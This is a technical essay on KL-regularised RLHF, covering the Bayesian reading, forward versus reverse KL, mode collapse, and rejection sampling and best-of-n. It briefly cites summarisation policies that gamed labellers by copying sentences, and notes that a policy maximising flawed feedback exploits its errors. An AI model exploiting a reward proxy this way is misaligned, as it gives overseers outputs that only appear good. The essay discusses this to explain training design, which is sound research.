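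Subtracting 2 from every reward in the example leaves π* unchanged and makes every exp(r) at most 1, so each can be treated as the probability that a reviewer approves the answer. If the reviewer approves A with probability e⁻² = 0.135, B with probability e⁻¹ = 0.368, and C always, then 37.8% of the reference model's answers are approved. An approved answer is A, B or C with probability 0.179, 0.292 or 0.529, which is exactly the tilted distribution. With β = 0.5, the tilted distribution is instead that of answers approved by two independent reviewers, so a smaller β corresponds to more evidence.

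A neural network generally cannot represent this posterior exactly. Variational inference, a standard method for such cases, fits a simpler distribution by maximising a lower bound on the log-probability of the evidence. The gap between the bound and the true value is the KL divergence from the fitted distribution to the posterior. In RLHF, J/β is such a bound on log Z. In the example, it starts at 0.700 and can rise to 1.027.

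Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish choosing the target distribution, which they call modelling, from approximating it, which they call inference. Either can fail separately. The gap that Ziegler and colleagues found after two million episodes was a failure of inference. Their summarisation experiments had a problem with the target, which a better optimiser would not have fixed. The policies copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, and labellers preferred the results to human-written summaries. The researchers suspected that labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

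Korbak and colleagues make the more ambitious claim that RLHF succeeds because it minimises a divergence, not because it maximises a reward. Their first piece of evidence is that reinforcement learning without the penalty tends to make text repetitive and less fluent. They say that this would be a problem even with a perfect reward, because the optimum puts all its probability on the best response. Their second is that Generative Distributional Control, which minimises the forward KL to a similar target, gives comparable results. This method is not reinforcement learning, since it averages over the target instead of the policy. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), describes RLHF as a special case of distribution matching. Distribution matching also allows targets that no finite reward produces exactly when β is positive, such as one that rules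 out every response containing a curse and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest.

As proved above, J and −KL(π || π*) differ only by a constant and a factor of β, so their gradients point in the same direction at every policy. Experiments with this objective alone therefore cannot show which description explains its success, and the evidence has to come from other methods. Generative Distributional Control shows that reinforcement learning is not necessary, but its target still depends on what the developers want to reward. The successful runs with β = 0 weaken the claim that reinforcement learning fails without a penalty. One possible defence is that these policies stay near the reference model anyway. Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that training starts there and rarely continues to convergence.

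### Is the posterior what developers want?

Critics who discussed the paper online accepted the mathematics but questioned the goal. One argued that developers should often want a policy with almost no entropy, because a model should give the response that looks best given what it knows. In the example, the posterior gives A, the worst answer, 18% of the time, which is hard to justify if A is a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. When a user wants ten different drafts, the critic would reward variety. When a model makes several attempts at a problem, the reward for each attempt should account for the earlier failures, which already discourages repetition. On this view, staying close to web text is a shortcut whose main practical benefits are keeping the policy exploring and slowing its changes enough for the reward model to keep up.

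The reply was that this requires a reward people can trust. If human feedback on hard questions will always contain errors, a policy that maximises it will find those errors, and staying close to human text limits the damage. It also means the reward model only needs to be accurate on text that resembles what people write. Some researchers want the posterior for its own sake. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat a pretrained model as a predictor of the world and want to use it by conditioning it on chosen observations. They count reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as one way to do this, though they are unsure whether a predictive model is the best description of what RLHF produces.

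The disagreement is partly about whether a language model is meant to make decisions or to model text that people might write. Randomness in decisions needs a justification, and in many tasks there is none, whereas a model of text is meant to provide a distribution. The decision-making view better fits systems that act in several steps. When a model queries a search engine, the policy cannot change the probabilities of the text that the search engine returns. The proof above assumes that the policy chooses every token, so in this case the policy may be unable to produce the tilted distribution over whole sequences.

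Korbak and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their Bayesian account. Earlier RLHF experiments had found that expected reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training, which the account did not yet explain. It also takes the reward model as given, although such models are imperfect proxies for human preferences and the people who supply the judgements often disagree. It offers little help in choosing settings such as β. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit posts, and Bayes' rule gives no reason to prefer either value.

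## What the direction of the divergence changes

Maximum likelihood minimises a forward KL, and RLHF minimises a reverse KL. Researchers usually call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a region to which the target gives high probability. A model that cannot match the target spreads its probability over all the target's modes under forward KL, but concentrates it on one of them under reverse KL. This is correct for such a model, but it is a weaker explanation of why RLHF makes a model's answers less varied, because the target of RLHF may itself have only one mode.

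### A model too limited for its target

Suppose the target answers a question with "New York" 60% of the time and "Los Angeles" 40% of the time, and the model's second word cannot depend on its first. Minimising the forward KL gives each word its correct overall frequency, so the model begins with "New" 60% of the time and ends with "York" 60% of the time. It answers "New York" 36% of the time, "Los Angeles" 16%, and "New Angeles" and "Los York" 24% each. The forward KL is then 0.673 nats. A model that always answered "New York" would have an infinite forward KL, because the target also produces "Los Angeles".

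Under reverse KL, giving any probability to an invented city makes the divergence infinite, and only two models avoid this. Always answering "New York" has a reverse KL of −log 0.6 = 0.511 nats, and always answering "Los Angeles" has one of 0.916 nats, so the best model always answers "New York". It never names a non-existent city, which the model trained with forward KL does 48% of the time, but it also never gives the valid answer "Los Angeles".

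The same calculation works for any target made of separate components. Let component i have weight w_i and distribution p_i, with no overlap between components. If the model q produces only responses from component i, then p(y) = w_i p_i(y) for every response it gives, and

KL(q || p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / (w_i p_i(y))] = KL(q || p_i) − log w_i

If the target is a mixture of components that don't overlap, a model that matches component i perfectly and omits the rest has a reverse KL of −log w_i, where w_i is that component's share of the target's probability. This is 0.693 nats for a component with half the probability and 4.6 nats for one with 1%. Nothing else about the missing components affects the reverse KL. The forward KL of the same model is infinite.

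In the example with three answers, the tilted distribution gives C a probability of 0.529. A policy that always answers C therefore has a reverse KL of 0.637 nats to the tilted distribution. Up to rounding, this equals the gap between the policy's objective of 0.391 and the maximum of 1.027.

### A model that can match its target

Forward and reverse KL are both zero only when the model equals the target, so a model that can represent the target has the same optimum in either direction. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) illustrates this with a two-peaked target. A single bell curve, which cannot match the target, covered both peaks under forward KL and chose one under reverse KL. A model with a separate probability for each outcome recovered both peaks in either direction.

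The direction can still affect how quickly training gets there. With softmax scores z_i, the forward KL has the gradient q_i − p_i, as in maximum likelihood training. For the reverse KL it is

∂KL(q || p)/∂z_i = q_i [log (q_i / p_i) − KL(q || p)]

The reverse KL gradient for each answer has q_i as a factor, so it is small for answers the model rarely gives. Suppose the target is the tilted distribution, and the policy gives C a probability of 0.001 and splits the rest between A and B in the ratio 5 to 3. The gradient for C is then −0.528 under forward KL but only −0.007 under reverse KL. C's probability would eventually recover under either, but much more slowly under reverse KL.

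### How the reward and β shape the target

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the loss of variety in RLHF comes from the tilted distribution rather than from mode-seeking. The reward, the reference model and β together determine that distribution, and with common settings it puts nearly all its probability on one kind of response. A collapsed policy may therefore correctly optimize the objective that the developers chose.

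The tilted distribution multiplies the reference odds between two answers by exp(reward gap/β). At β = 0.1, a gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148, so two answers that were equally likely end up with probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7%. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, a gap of only 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 10⁴³. Minimising the forward KL to the same target would lead to the same distribution.

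If two answers have equal rewards, their odds stay the same as under the reference model at any β, so weakening the penalty doesn't make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one. If the rarer answer has the higher reward, the two are equally likely when β equals the reward gap divided by the gap in their reference log-probabilities. Among the three answers, A is 2.5 times as likely as C under the reference model and its reward is lower by 2, so they are equally likely at β = 2/log 2.5 = 2.18. In a simulation with two good responses, GX-Chen and colleagues predicted that the policy's preference would switch at a β of about 0.132, and the trained policy's preference switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

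One might hope to keep more variety by reversing the penalty, so that it becomes KL(π_ref || π). But this also changes the target. The optimum becomes

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities sum to one. For the three answers with β = 1, Λ is 2.353 and the probabilities are 0.212, 0.222 and 0.566, compared with 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529 for the usual penalty. The entropy is slightly lower, at 0.985 nats instead of 1.004. With β = 0.1, the reversed penalty does preserve more, giving 0.025, 0.029 and 0.946 where the usual penalty gives C almost everything. However, it preserves whatever the reference model says, and A, the worst answer, is nearly as likely as B.

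*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that reversing the penalty is equivalent to changing the reward. The reversed penalty with reward r has the same optimum as the usual penalty with reward −β log(Λ − r), plus any constant. In the example, this replaces the rewards 0, 1 and 2 with 0, 0.553 and 1.896. The order of the rewards never changes, and equal rewards remain equal, so reversing the penalty doesn't make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one.

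GX-Chen and colleagues therefore rescale the reward to produce the target they want. They set a threshold for a good response and take the good response that is most likely under the reference model as an anchor, z. Every good response y then receives

r̄(y) = r(z) + β log [π_ref(z) / π_ref(y)]

The second term cancels the reference model's preferences, so all good responses are equally likely at the optimum. Other responses keep their original rewards. If the threshold is 1 and β = 1, B is the anchor and the reward of C becomes 1.405. B and C then each have a probability of 0.383, and A has 0.235. The drawback is that C loses its advantage over B, and A becomes more likely than before. With β = 0.1, A has a probability close to zero, and B and C have about half each.

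The paper's simplest test rewarded Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, for printing either 1 or 2. With the ordinary reward, all but one of the runs ended with a single answer, usually 1, which the base model preferred. With the rescaled reward, many runs produced both numbers almost equally often. Under the tilted distribution, equal rewards should preserve the base model's odds of 1 against 2. This explains why 1 stayed ahead, but not why 2 disappeared, unless 2 was already very rare.

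The gains were smaller on realistic tasks. For open-ended chat, the rescaled reward raised the score given by a separate reward model from 1.28 to 1.45, and the average number of distinct kinds of answer from 3.88 to 4.14. The standard errors were about 0.10 and 0.24, so the increase in kinds of answer could easily be noise. In a drug-design task, the number of unique high-scoring molecules rose from 6,569 to 6,834, but broader measures of chemical variety did not improve.

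### Rewards that are only right or wrong

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) studies verifiable rewards of 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. One of its examples has five possible outputs with reference probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are correct.

Without a penalty, any mixture of the three correct outputs is optimal, and so is always giving the first one, as with tied rewards at β = 0. Among these policies, a KL penalty favors the one closest to the reference model. This is the filtered model, which is the reference model conditioned on its response being correct. Its probabilities are 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0 and 0, and its KL divergence from the reference model is −log 0.5 = 0.693 nats. A policy that always gives the first output has a divergence of 2.303 nats.

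As β falls, the tilted distribution approaches the filtered model. The total probability of correct outputs is 0.731 at β = 1, 0.993 at β = 0.2 and 0.99995 at β = 0.1, while the ratios among their probabilities stay the same. By the component formula above, the KL divergence from the filtered model to the tilted distribution is −log of that total, so it falls from 0.313 nats towards zero. The divergence in the opposite direction is infinite at every β, because the tilted distribution gives some probability to incorrect outputs and the filtered model gives them none.

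The filtered model can't be a direct target for reverse KL, because every ordinary language model gives some probability to wrong answers and would therefore have an infinite loss. The forward KL to the filtered model is finite, but estimating it requires samples from that model. The next section explains how to obtain them.

Dymetman also suggests choosing β through the share of correct responses that developers want. If the reference model is correct with probability a, the tilted distribution is correct with probability μ when

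β = 1 / [log (μ / (1 − μ)) + log ((1 − a) / a)]

To reach 90% accuracy, β should be 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time. Using the same β for both would make it hard to separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the reference model's accuracy.

The filtered model is the best policy at small β only if the network can represent it. Otherwise, the objective has to choose among imperfect policies. Dymetman compares two of them on the five outputs:

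| Policy | Probabilities of the five outputs | Correct | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.186, 0.409, 0.335, 0.028, 0.042 | 93% | 0.441 |
| Concentrated | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01 | 98% | 1.223 |

Matching the filtered model would require moving 7% of the varied policy's probability and 54% of the concentrated policy's. But the concentrated policy has 0.05 more reward and 0.782 nats more KL, so it scores higher on the objective whenever β is below 0.05/0.782, or about 0.064. The smaller β is, the more variety can be lost for a small gain in accuracy and still raise the score.

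Dymetman trained a small model on sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence was correct if its first and last tokens matched, but the model could condition only on the previous token when choosing the next, so the easiest way to succeed was to repeat one token. At β = 0.2, the three sequences of identical tokens had 97% of the probability, and at β = 0.1 a single sequence had 97%. The filtered model gives nearly half its probability to the other six correct sequences, which the trained model rarely produced.

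Dymetman treats this collapse as a failure, since the same small model could have come much closer to the filtered model. However, the version with the lowest forward KL was correct only 39% of the time, little better than the original 35%, which is the same problem as in the "New Angeles" example. Someone who needs one correct answer would prefer the collapsed policy. It is uncertain how far real language models face this choice. Dymetman cites proofs that some simple checks produce filtered models that no standard language model can match, but he presents the collapse as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

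### Concentration during training

Variety can also disappear when the target is broad and the model can represent it. Dymetman made his small model flexible enough to match the filtered model, yet training from the reference model at small β still collapsed. Starting instead from a solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the problem.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, attribute the collapse to feedback during training. A correct solution with a small early lead appears more often in the policy's samples, so it receives more reinforcement and appears more often still. A rare solution hardly ever appears, and its expected contribution to the gradient shrinks with its probability. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly holds that maximising expected reward creates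 the pressure to concentrate and that the KL penalty merely opposes it.

D'Aliberti and colleagues measured the effect using tasks in which an automatic checker identifies which valid solution a model has produced. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with three methods on five kinds of task, and the variety among correct answers fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On Python problems, the base model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way, while one trained version did so for 22. As a remedy, they store one example of each solution the policy finds and train on the stored examples with equal weight. This extra loss is maximum likelihood, so it minimises a forward KL to a uniform distribution over the stored examples. Adding it improved both accuracy and variety on average across the tasks.

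### Tests of other divergences

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, tested whether mode-covering divergences preserve variety during training with verifiable rewards. They started from GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Before training, they sampled eight responses to each prompt to identify the prompts the model already answered well. They trained the model only to minimise a divergence from the reference model on those prompts, and only to maximise the reward on the harder ones.

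One of their versions used forward KL, and another used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint. The table shows results in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on SQL database queries. Pass@16 is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 16 attempts. Bird is the SQL benchmark used in training, and Spider is another SQL benchmark. The last column averages six mathematics benchmarks that allow between 8 and 64 attempts.

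| Model | One attempt, Bird | Pass@16, Bird | Pass@16, Spider | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.35 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.37 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.45 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 60.98 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.23 |

Forward and reverse KL perform almost equally on Bird, but forward KL is clearly better on tasks outside the training data. Its loss amounts to supervised training on correct responses from the reference model, and it may work mainly as rehearsal. The forward KL method also differs from the reverse KL baseline in splitting the data. When Li and colleagues applied both losses to every prompt with Jensen–Shannon divergence, pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6, but accuracy on one attempt fell to 57.4, below plain GRPO. The result therefore depends on both the direction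 of the divergence and which prompts it is applied to.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, took the filtered model as their target and varied the divergence between forward and reverse KL. Dymetman, a co-author, reports that settings nearer forward KL gave more varied solutions, with a trade-off between variety and precision. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, approximated forward KL within each group of sampled responses, using a target proportional to exp(reward/α), where α is a temperature. Their loss was a squared error, chosen for stability. On hard optimisation problems, such as finding short routes, their method scored 43.9% for solution quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. The samples still came from the policy, so the method could not restore a solution that the policy had stopped producing.

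Reverse KL did better than forward KL in a test on mathematics. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a penalty that, for each token, also counts the divergence at later tokens. They compared the two directions using the same estimator, and reverse KL had the higher pass@16 on five of six benchmarks. It scored 84.8% against 75.6% on MATH500 and 32.2% against 22.3% on AIME24, but forward KL led by 18.9% to 11.8% on AIME25. Yao and colleagues suggest that forward KL kept the entropy higher than is useful for mathematics. The result also depended heavily on the details of the estimator, since subtracting a rough baseline reduced the reverse KL score on MATH500 to 68.3%, below forward KL.

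These experiments differ in what they change. Kruszewski and colleagues changed the divergence but kept the target fixed, whereas Yao and colleagues reversed the penalty, which also changes the optimum. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that forward KL clearly beat reverse KL, but the comparison distribution was a modified copy of the current policy that the policy was not meant to match exactly. A looser constraint may have helped for that reason alone.

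### Distillation in both directions

Distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher, gives a cleaner contrast because the target is the teacher in both directions. Training the student by maximum likelihood on responses the teacher generates minimises KL(teacher || student) and requires only the teacher's text. If the student generates the responses and the teacher scores them, training can minimise KL(student || teacher) instead. This requires the teacher's log-probabilities, but it gives the student feedback on its own mistakes, which supervised fine-tuning does not.

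In the city example, a limited student trained on the teacher's text would sometimes answer "New Angeles". A student trained with reverse KL on its own text would learn to avoid that answer, because the teacher gives it no probability. It would learn to always answer "New York" instead.

*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that lets developers choose the source of the training text separately from the divergence they compute at each token. For example, they can compute the forward KL between next-token distributions after prefixes generated by the student. By the chain rule, the total is not the KL divergence between whole responses in either direction, but it is still zero when the student matches the teacher.

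Distillation with reverse KL is also a special case of the RLHF objective. If the reward is β log [teacher(y) / π_ref(y)], the reference probabilities cancel and the objective becomes −β KL(π || teacher). *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a reward of this kind to give reinforcement learning a target with two modes. With a uniform teacher, the rewards for the three answers would be −0.405, 0.105 and 0.511. The tilted distribution is then uniform, so a reverse KL objective can have a target that is as varied as possible.

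### Forgetting

Fine-tuning on a new task often damages older abilities. Supervised fine-tuning can do this even though it is mode-covering, because it covers only the new demonstrations. These may not involve the older abilities and may be far from anything the model would write. Reinforcement learning reinforces responses that the model already produces, so it can often learn the task with a smaller change to the model.

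In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that the KL divergence between the base model and the tuned model, measured on the new task, closely predicted forgetting. In a small experiment with image classifiers, it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). They argue that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because, among the many policies that solve a task, it tends to find one close to the base model.

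The explicit KL penalty does not seem to be the main reason. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning and traced the advantage mostly to training on the policy's own samples. The penalty also did not improve mathematics scores in the SQL experiment by Li and colleagues. After training, the model with a reverse KL penalty scored 48.45%, compared with 52.37% for the model without a penalty.

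## Rejection sampling, best-of-n and training on what is kept

Developers can compute a response's probability under the tilted distribution π*, up to the unknown factor Z, but they can't sample from π* directly. Sampling from it one token at a time, as language models generate text, would require computing, at every token, the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the response might continue. Sampling from the reference model is easy, and rejection sampling turns its responses into samples from π* by discarding some of them. Several training methods build on this idea by generating responses, keeping the good ones and fine-tuning on them.

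### Rejection sampling

Let r_max be the highest reward that any response can get. Draw a response y from the reference model and accept it with probability

a(y) = exp((r(y) − r_max)/β)

If the response fails, discard it and draw again. The exponent is never positive, so a(y) is always a valid probability. The chance that a draw is y and survives is

π_ref(y) a(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) × exp(−r_max/β)

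The last factor is the same for every response. The accepted responses therefore have probabilities proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), which is the tilted distribution, and the procedure never has to compute Z. For the three answers with β = 1:

| Answer | π_ref | Acceptance probability | Drawn and accepted | Share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.068 | 0.179 |
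| B | 0.3 | 0.368 | 0.110 | 0.292 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.529 |
| Sum | 1 | | 0.378 | 1 |

So 37.8% of draws are accepted, and each accepted answer takes 2.65 draws on average. The reviewer in the Bayesian reading of RLHF approved answers with these same probabilities. The acceptance rate equals Z exp(−r_max/β), so it can also be used to estimate Z. Here 0.378 × e² recovers Z = 2.793.

### Why the cost explodes

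The average number of draws per accepted response is exp(r_max/β)/Z. This is also the ratio π*(y)/π_ref(y) for a response with the highest reward, and no other response has a larger ratio. KL(π* || π_ref) is an average of the logarithms of these ratios, so it can't exceed the logarithm of the largest one. Hence

average draws per accepted response ≥ exp(KL(π* || π_ref))

In the example, this minimum is only e^0.323 = 1.38 draws. It rises to about 22,000 for a tilted distribution 10 nats from the reference model, the distance Ziegler and colleagues aimed for when training a model to write cheerful text. The model has to generate a complete response for every draw, including those that are rejected.

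As β falls, the acceptance rate approaches the reference probability of the responses with the highest reward. In the example, the rate is 25.0% at β = 0.5 and 20.0% at β = 0.1, and it goes no lower because the reference model produces C, the highest-reward response, 20% of the time. If the best response had a probability of one in a million, getting one accepted response at small β would take about a million draws on average.

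With a verifiable reward and a reference model that is right 1% of the time, rejection sampling needs about 100 draws per accepted response at β = 0.1. At β = 1 it needs only 2.7 draws, but just 2.7% of the accepted responses are correct. The method needs few draws when the target distribution is close to the reference model's.

Developers also need to know r_max, and a learned reward model has no obvious maximum. If they set the bound too high by 1 with β = 0.1, the acceptance rate falls by another factor of 22,000. If they set it too low, they accept every response with a reward above the bound, and the samples come from the tilted distribution for a reward capped at the bound. A bound of 1 in the example would give A, B and C probabilities of 0.269, 0.439 and 0.292, so C would lose its advantage over B.

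### Best-of-n

Best-of-n avoids both problems by drawing n responses from the reference model and keeping the one with the highest reward. It always takes n draws and doesn't require choosing β or r_max. Many papers also call this rejection sampling, although the two procedures produce different distributions. For example, *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's Llama 2 as fine-tuned on best-of-n outputs, while *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) cites it as an example of rejection sampling.

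Suppose no two responses have the same reward. Let F(y) be the reference probability of a reward no higher than r(y), and F⁻(y) the probability of a strictly lower one. All n draws have rewards no higher than r(y) with probability F(y)ⁿ, so the best of them is y with probability

π⁽ⁿ⁾(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

With n = 3, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.125, 0.387 and 0.488. The expected reward is 1.363, close to the 1.350 of the tilted distribution at β = 1, but best-of-3 gives B more often and A and C less often. No value of β makes the two distributions match, because under the tilted distribution each extra unit of reward adds the same amount, 1/β, to the log-ratio with the reference model. Under best-of-3, the log-ratio rises by 1.64 from A to B and by only 0.64 from B to C.

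This is because best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards. If C's reward were 10 instead of 2, best-of-3 would give the same probabilities, while the tilted distribution would produce C more than 99.9% of the time. Ignoring the size of the rewards helps when a reward model ranks responses well but its scores have no reliable scale, and hurts when one answer is far better than the rest.

Papers that use best-of-n usually give its KL divergence from the reference model as log n − (n − 1)/n. To see where this comes from, suppose there are so many responses that each has a negligible probability, and let u be the fraction of the reference distribution that a response beats. Under the reference model, u is uniform between 0 and 1. Under best-of-n its density is n uⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is the average of log(n uⁿ⁻¹) over best-of-n samples:

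log n + (n − 1) E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

because E[log u] is −1/n. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound when single responses have appreciable probability. The example shows how far off it can be:

| n | A | B | C | Actual KL (nats) | Formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.347 | 0.590 | 0.560 | 0.636 |
| 16 | 0.000 | 0.028 | 0.972 | 1.470 | 1.835 |
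| 64 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.609 | 3.175 |

The actual divergence can't exceed log 5 = 1.609, because best-of-n can at most make C certain, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. If δ is the highest probability that the reference model gives to any one response, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. The formula is therefore nearly exact when n²δ is much smaller than 1. If δ is one in a million and n = 64, the error is below 0.01 nats. Long, open-ended responses often meet this condition, but one-word answers do not.

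For other cases, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate based on the reference probability of the selected response. With n = 16 and C selected, it gives 1.494 nats, much closer to the true 1.470 than the usual formula's result. Researchers compare methods by the reward they gain per unit of KL, so the usual formula's overestimate makes best-of-n look less efficient than it is.

### Fine-tuning on the kept responses

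Rejection sampling and best-of-n leave the model unchanged, so every answer costs several generations for as long as the model is in use. Developers can instead pay once, by fine-tuning the model on the responses they kept. The loss is the one from supervised fine-tuning, −log π(y) averaged over the kept responses. Since rejection sampling draws these from π*, the expected loss is

H(π*, π) = H(π*) + KL(π* || π)

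Training on the samples kept by rejection sampling is maximum likelihood, and it minimises the forward KL from the tilted distribution π*. A thousand draws from the reference model would leave about 68 A's, 110 B's and 200 C's, and fitting these by maximum likelihood gives the tilted distribution (0.179, 0.292, 0.529). RLHF has the same target but minimises the reverse KL, so when the policy can't represent π*, training on kept samples is mode-covering and RLHF is mode-seeking.

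The same argument applies to other ways of choosing which responses to keep. Fine-tuning on best-of-n outputs minimises the forward KL from π⁽ⁿ⁾. With a verifiable reward, keeping all and only the correct responses gives samples from the filtered model, which could not serve as a target for reverse KL. Preference methods also apply rejection sampling to pairs of responses.

With the filtered model as the target, the loss has two parts. Let π_f be the filtered model, p the probability that the policy answers correctly, and π_c the policy conditioned on being correct. For every correct response, π(y) = p π_c(y), so

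KL(π_f || π) = −log p + KL(π_f || π_c)

The first term penalises wrong answers, and the second penalises any change in the proportions of the correct ones. Neither term can be negative, so a policy with a forward KL of 0.02 nats is correct at least e^−0.02 ≈ 98% of the time. Low loss on the kept responses therefore guarantees a high success rate on the prompts they came from, provided the loss is measured on fresh samples rather than the training samples.

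This guarantee relies on an exact check. If success is partly random, conditioning on it may change the policy very little. Russo gives the example of two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, which the original policy chooses equally often. The better action makes up 50.5% of the successes, so training on them raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, only 1% of the possible gain. Human approval rates for two similar responses could easily be this close.

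Russo proves that the relative improvement from one exact round equals the χ² divergence between the new policy and the old one, which is the average of (π_new/π_old − 1)² over samples from the old policy. If we treat acceptance in the three-answer example as approval, one round raises the approval rate from 0.378 to 0.661, an increase of 75%, which matches the χ² divergence of 0.75. The divergence is never negative, so an exact round can't make the policy worse. A developer can also calculate the improvement from the two models' probabilities, without generating new responses. The result assumes that training matches the target exactly, which a network fitted to a finite sample will not do.

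### What repeated rounds lose

Developers often sample from the tuned model, filter its responses and train again, which can greatly reduce the sampling needed. A round of best-of-4 raises F to the fourth power, so three rounds with perfect fitting have the same target as one round of best-of-64, but need 12 draws per kept response instead of 64.

But each round also replaces the reference model, so the penalty only keeps the policy near the previous round's policy, not near the original one as intended. With rejection sampling at β = 1, the second round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r) again, which gives the tilted distribution for β = 0.5. After k rounds, the policy is the tilted distribution for β = 1/k, and its probability of answering C approaches 1 as k grows.

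Even with an exact check, repeated filtering can change the proportions of correct answers, because each round trains on a finite sample. With unlimited samples, filtering an already filtered model would leave it unchanged. But ten draws from the reference model contain no C 11% of the time. A model fitted exactly to the kept answers would then give C zero probability, and no later round could bring it back. A real network would still give C some probability, but less than before, which sets off the feedback that d'Aliberti and colleagues described. The second term of the two-part loss above keeps the proportions of correct answers close to those of the model that supplied the samples. If that model changes every round, the loss doesn't pull the proportions back to the original ones.

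Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, study repetition without these errors. They weight each action by its reward, scaled to between 0 and 1, in every round, and prove that the policy converges to the best policy that uses only actions the initial policy could take. If we scale the rewards of A, B and C to 0, 0.5 and 1, the policy is (0, 0.429, 0.571) after one round and (0, 0.273, 0.727) after two. Their bound guarantees an expected reward within 0.01 of the maximum after nine rounds, though seven are enough in this example.

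Progress is much slower when the actions are almost equally good. In Russo's example, each round multiplies the odds of the better action by 1.02, so it would take 230 rounds to choose it 99% of the time. Russo also notes that the method has no forced exploration and could stall if the policy collapses too early. This is the main practical danger, but the convergence theorem leaves it out because it assumes exact updates, which rule out the sampling errors that would cause such a collapse.

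### From filtering to the log of the pass rate

If developers draw new samples after every gradient step, the target π_f is the current policy's filtered version, so it equals π_c. KL(π_f || π_c) is then zero, which is its minimum, so its gradient is also zero. Each step therefore follows the gradient of log p, where p is the policy's current pass rate on the prompt.

Ordinary reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward maximises p itself. Since ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), the gradient is

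∇p = E_{y∼π}[r(y) ∇log π(y)]

REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, estimates this by averaging r(y) ∇log π(y) over samples from the policy. Dividing by p gives

∇log p = ∇p / p = E_{y∼π}[∇log π(y) | y is correct]

The likelihood gradient is an average over successful samples only. Suppose that C is the only correct answer and the policy over A, B and C is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The gradient of log p with respect to the three scores is then (−0.5, −0.3, 0.8), the same update that maximum likelihood would make if C were given as a demonstration. The gradient of p is one fifth of this.

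The two gradients differ only in length for a single prompt, but across many prompts they weight easy and hard ones differently. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that several popular algorithms each maximise an increasing function of the pass rate p, averaged over prompts. The function is p for REINFORCE and close to log p for training on a batch's correct samples. It is exactly log p if the developer keeps sampling until a fixed number of correct responses has appeared. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation, and in an idealised version the function is 2 arcsin √p.

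The derivative of each function is the weight on ∇p:

| Pass rate | Ordinary RL: 1 | GRPO: 1/√(p(1 − p)) | Maximum likelihood: 1/p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.05 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10.05 | 1.01 |

The weight of 100 at a pass rate of 0.01 multiplies a small gradient, because ∇p is small when success is rare. For a prompt with one correct answer, the derivative of p with respect to that answer's score is p(1 − p). Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the update to the score is proportional to this derivative, which is 0.0099 at a pass rate of 0.01 and 0.25 at a pass rate of 0.5, so the harder prompt gets an update about 25 times smaller. Maximum likelihood divides this derivative by p, which gives 0.99 and 0.5, so the harder prompt gets an update about twice as large.

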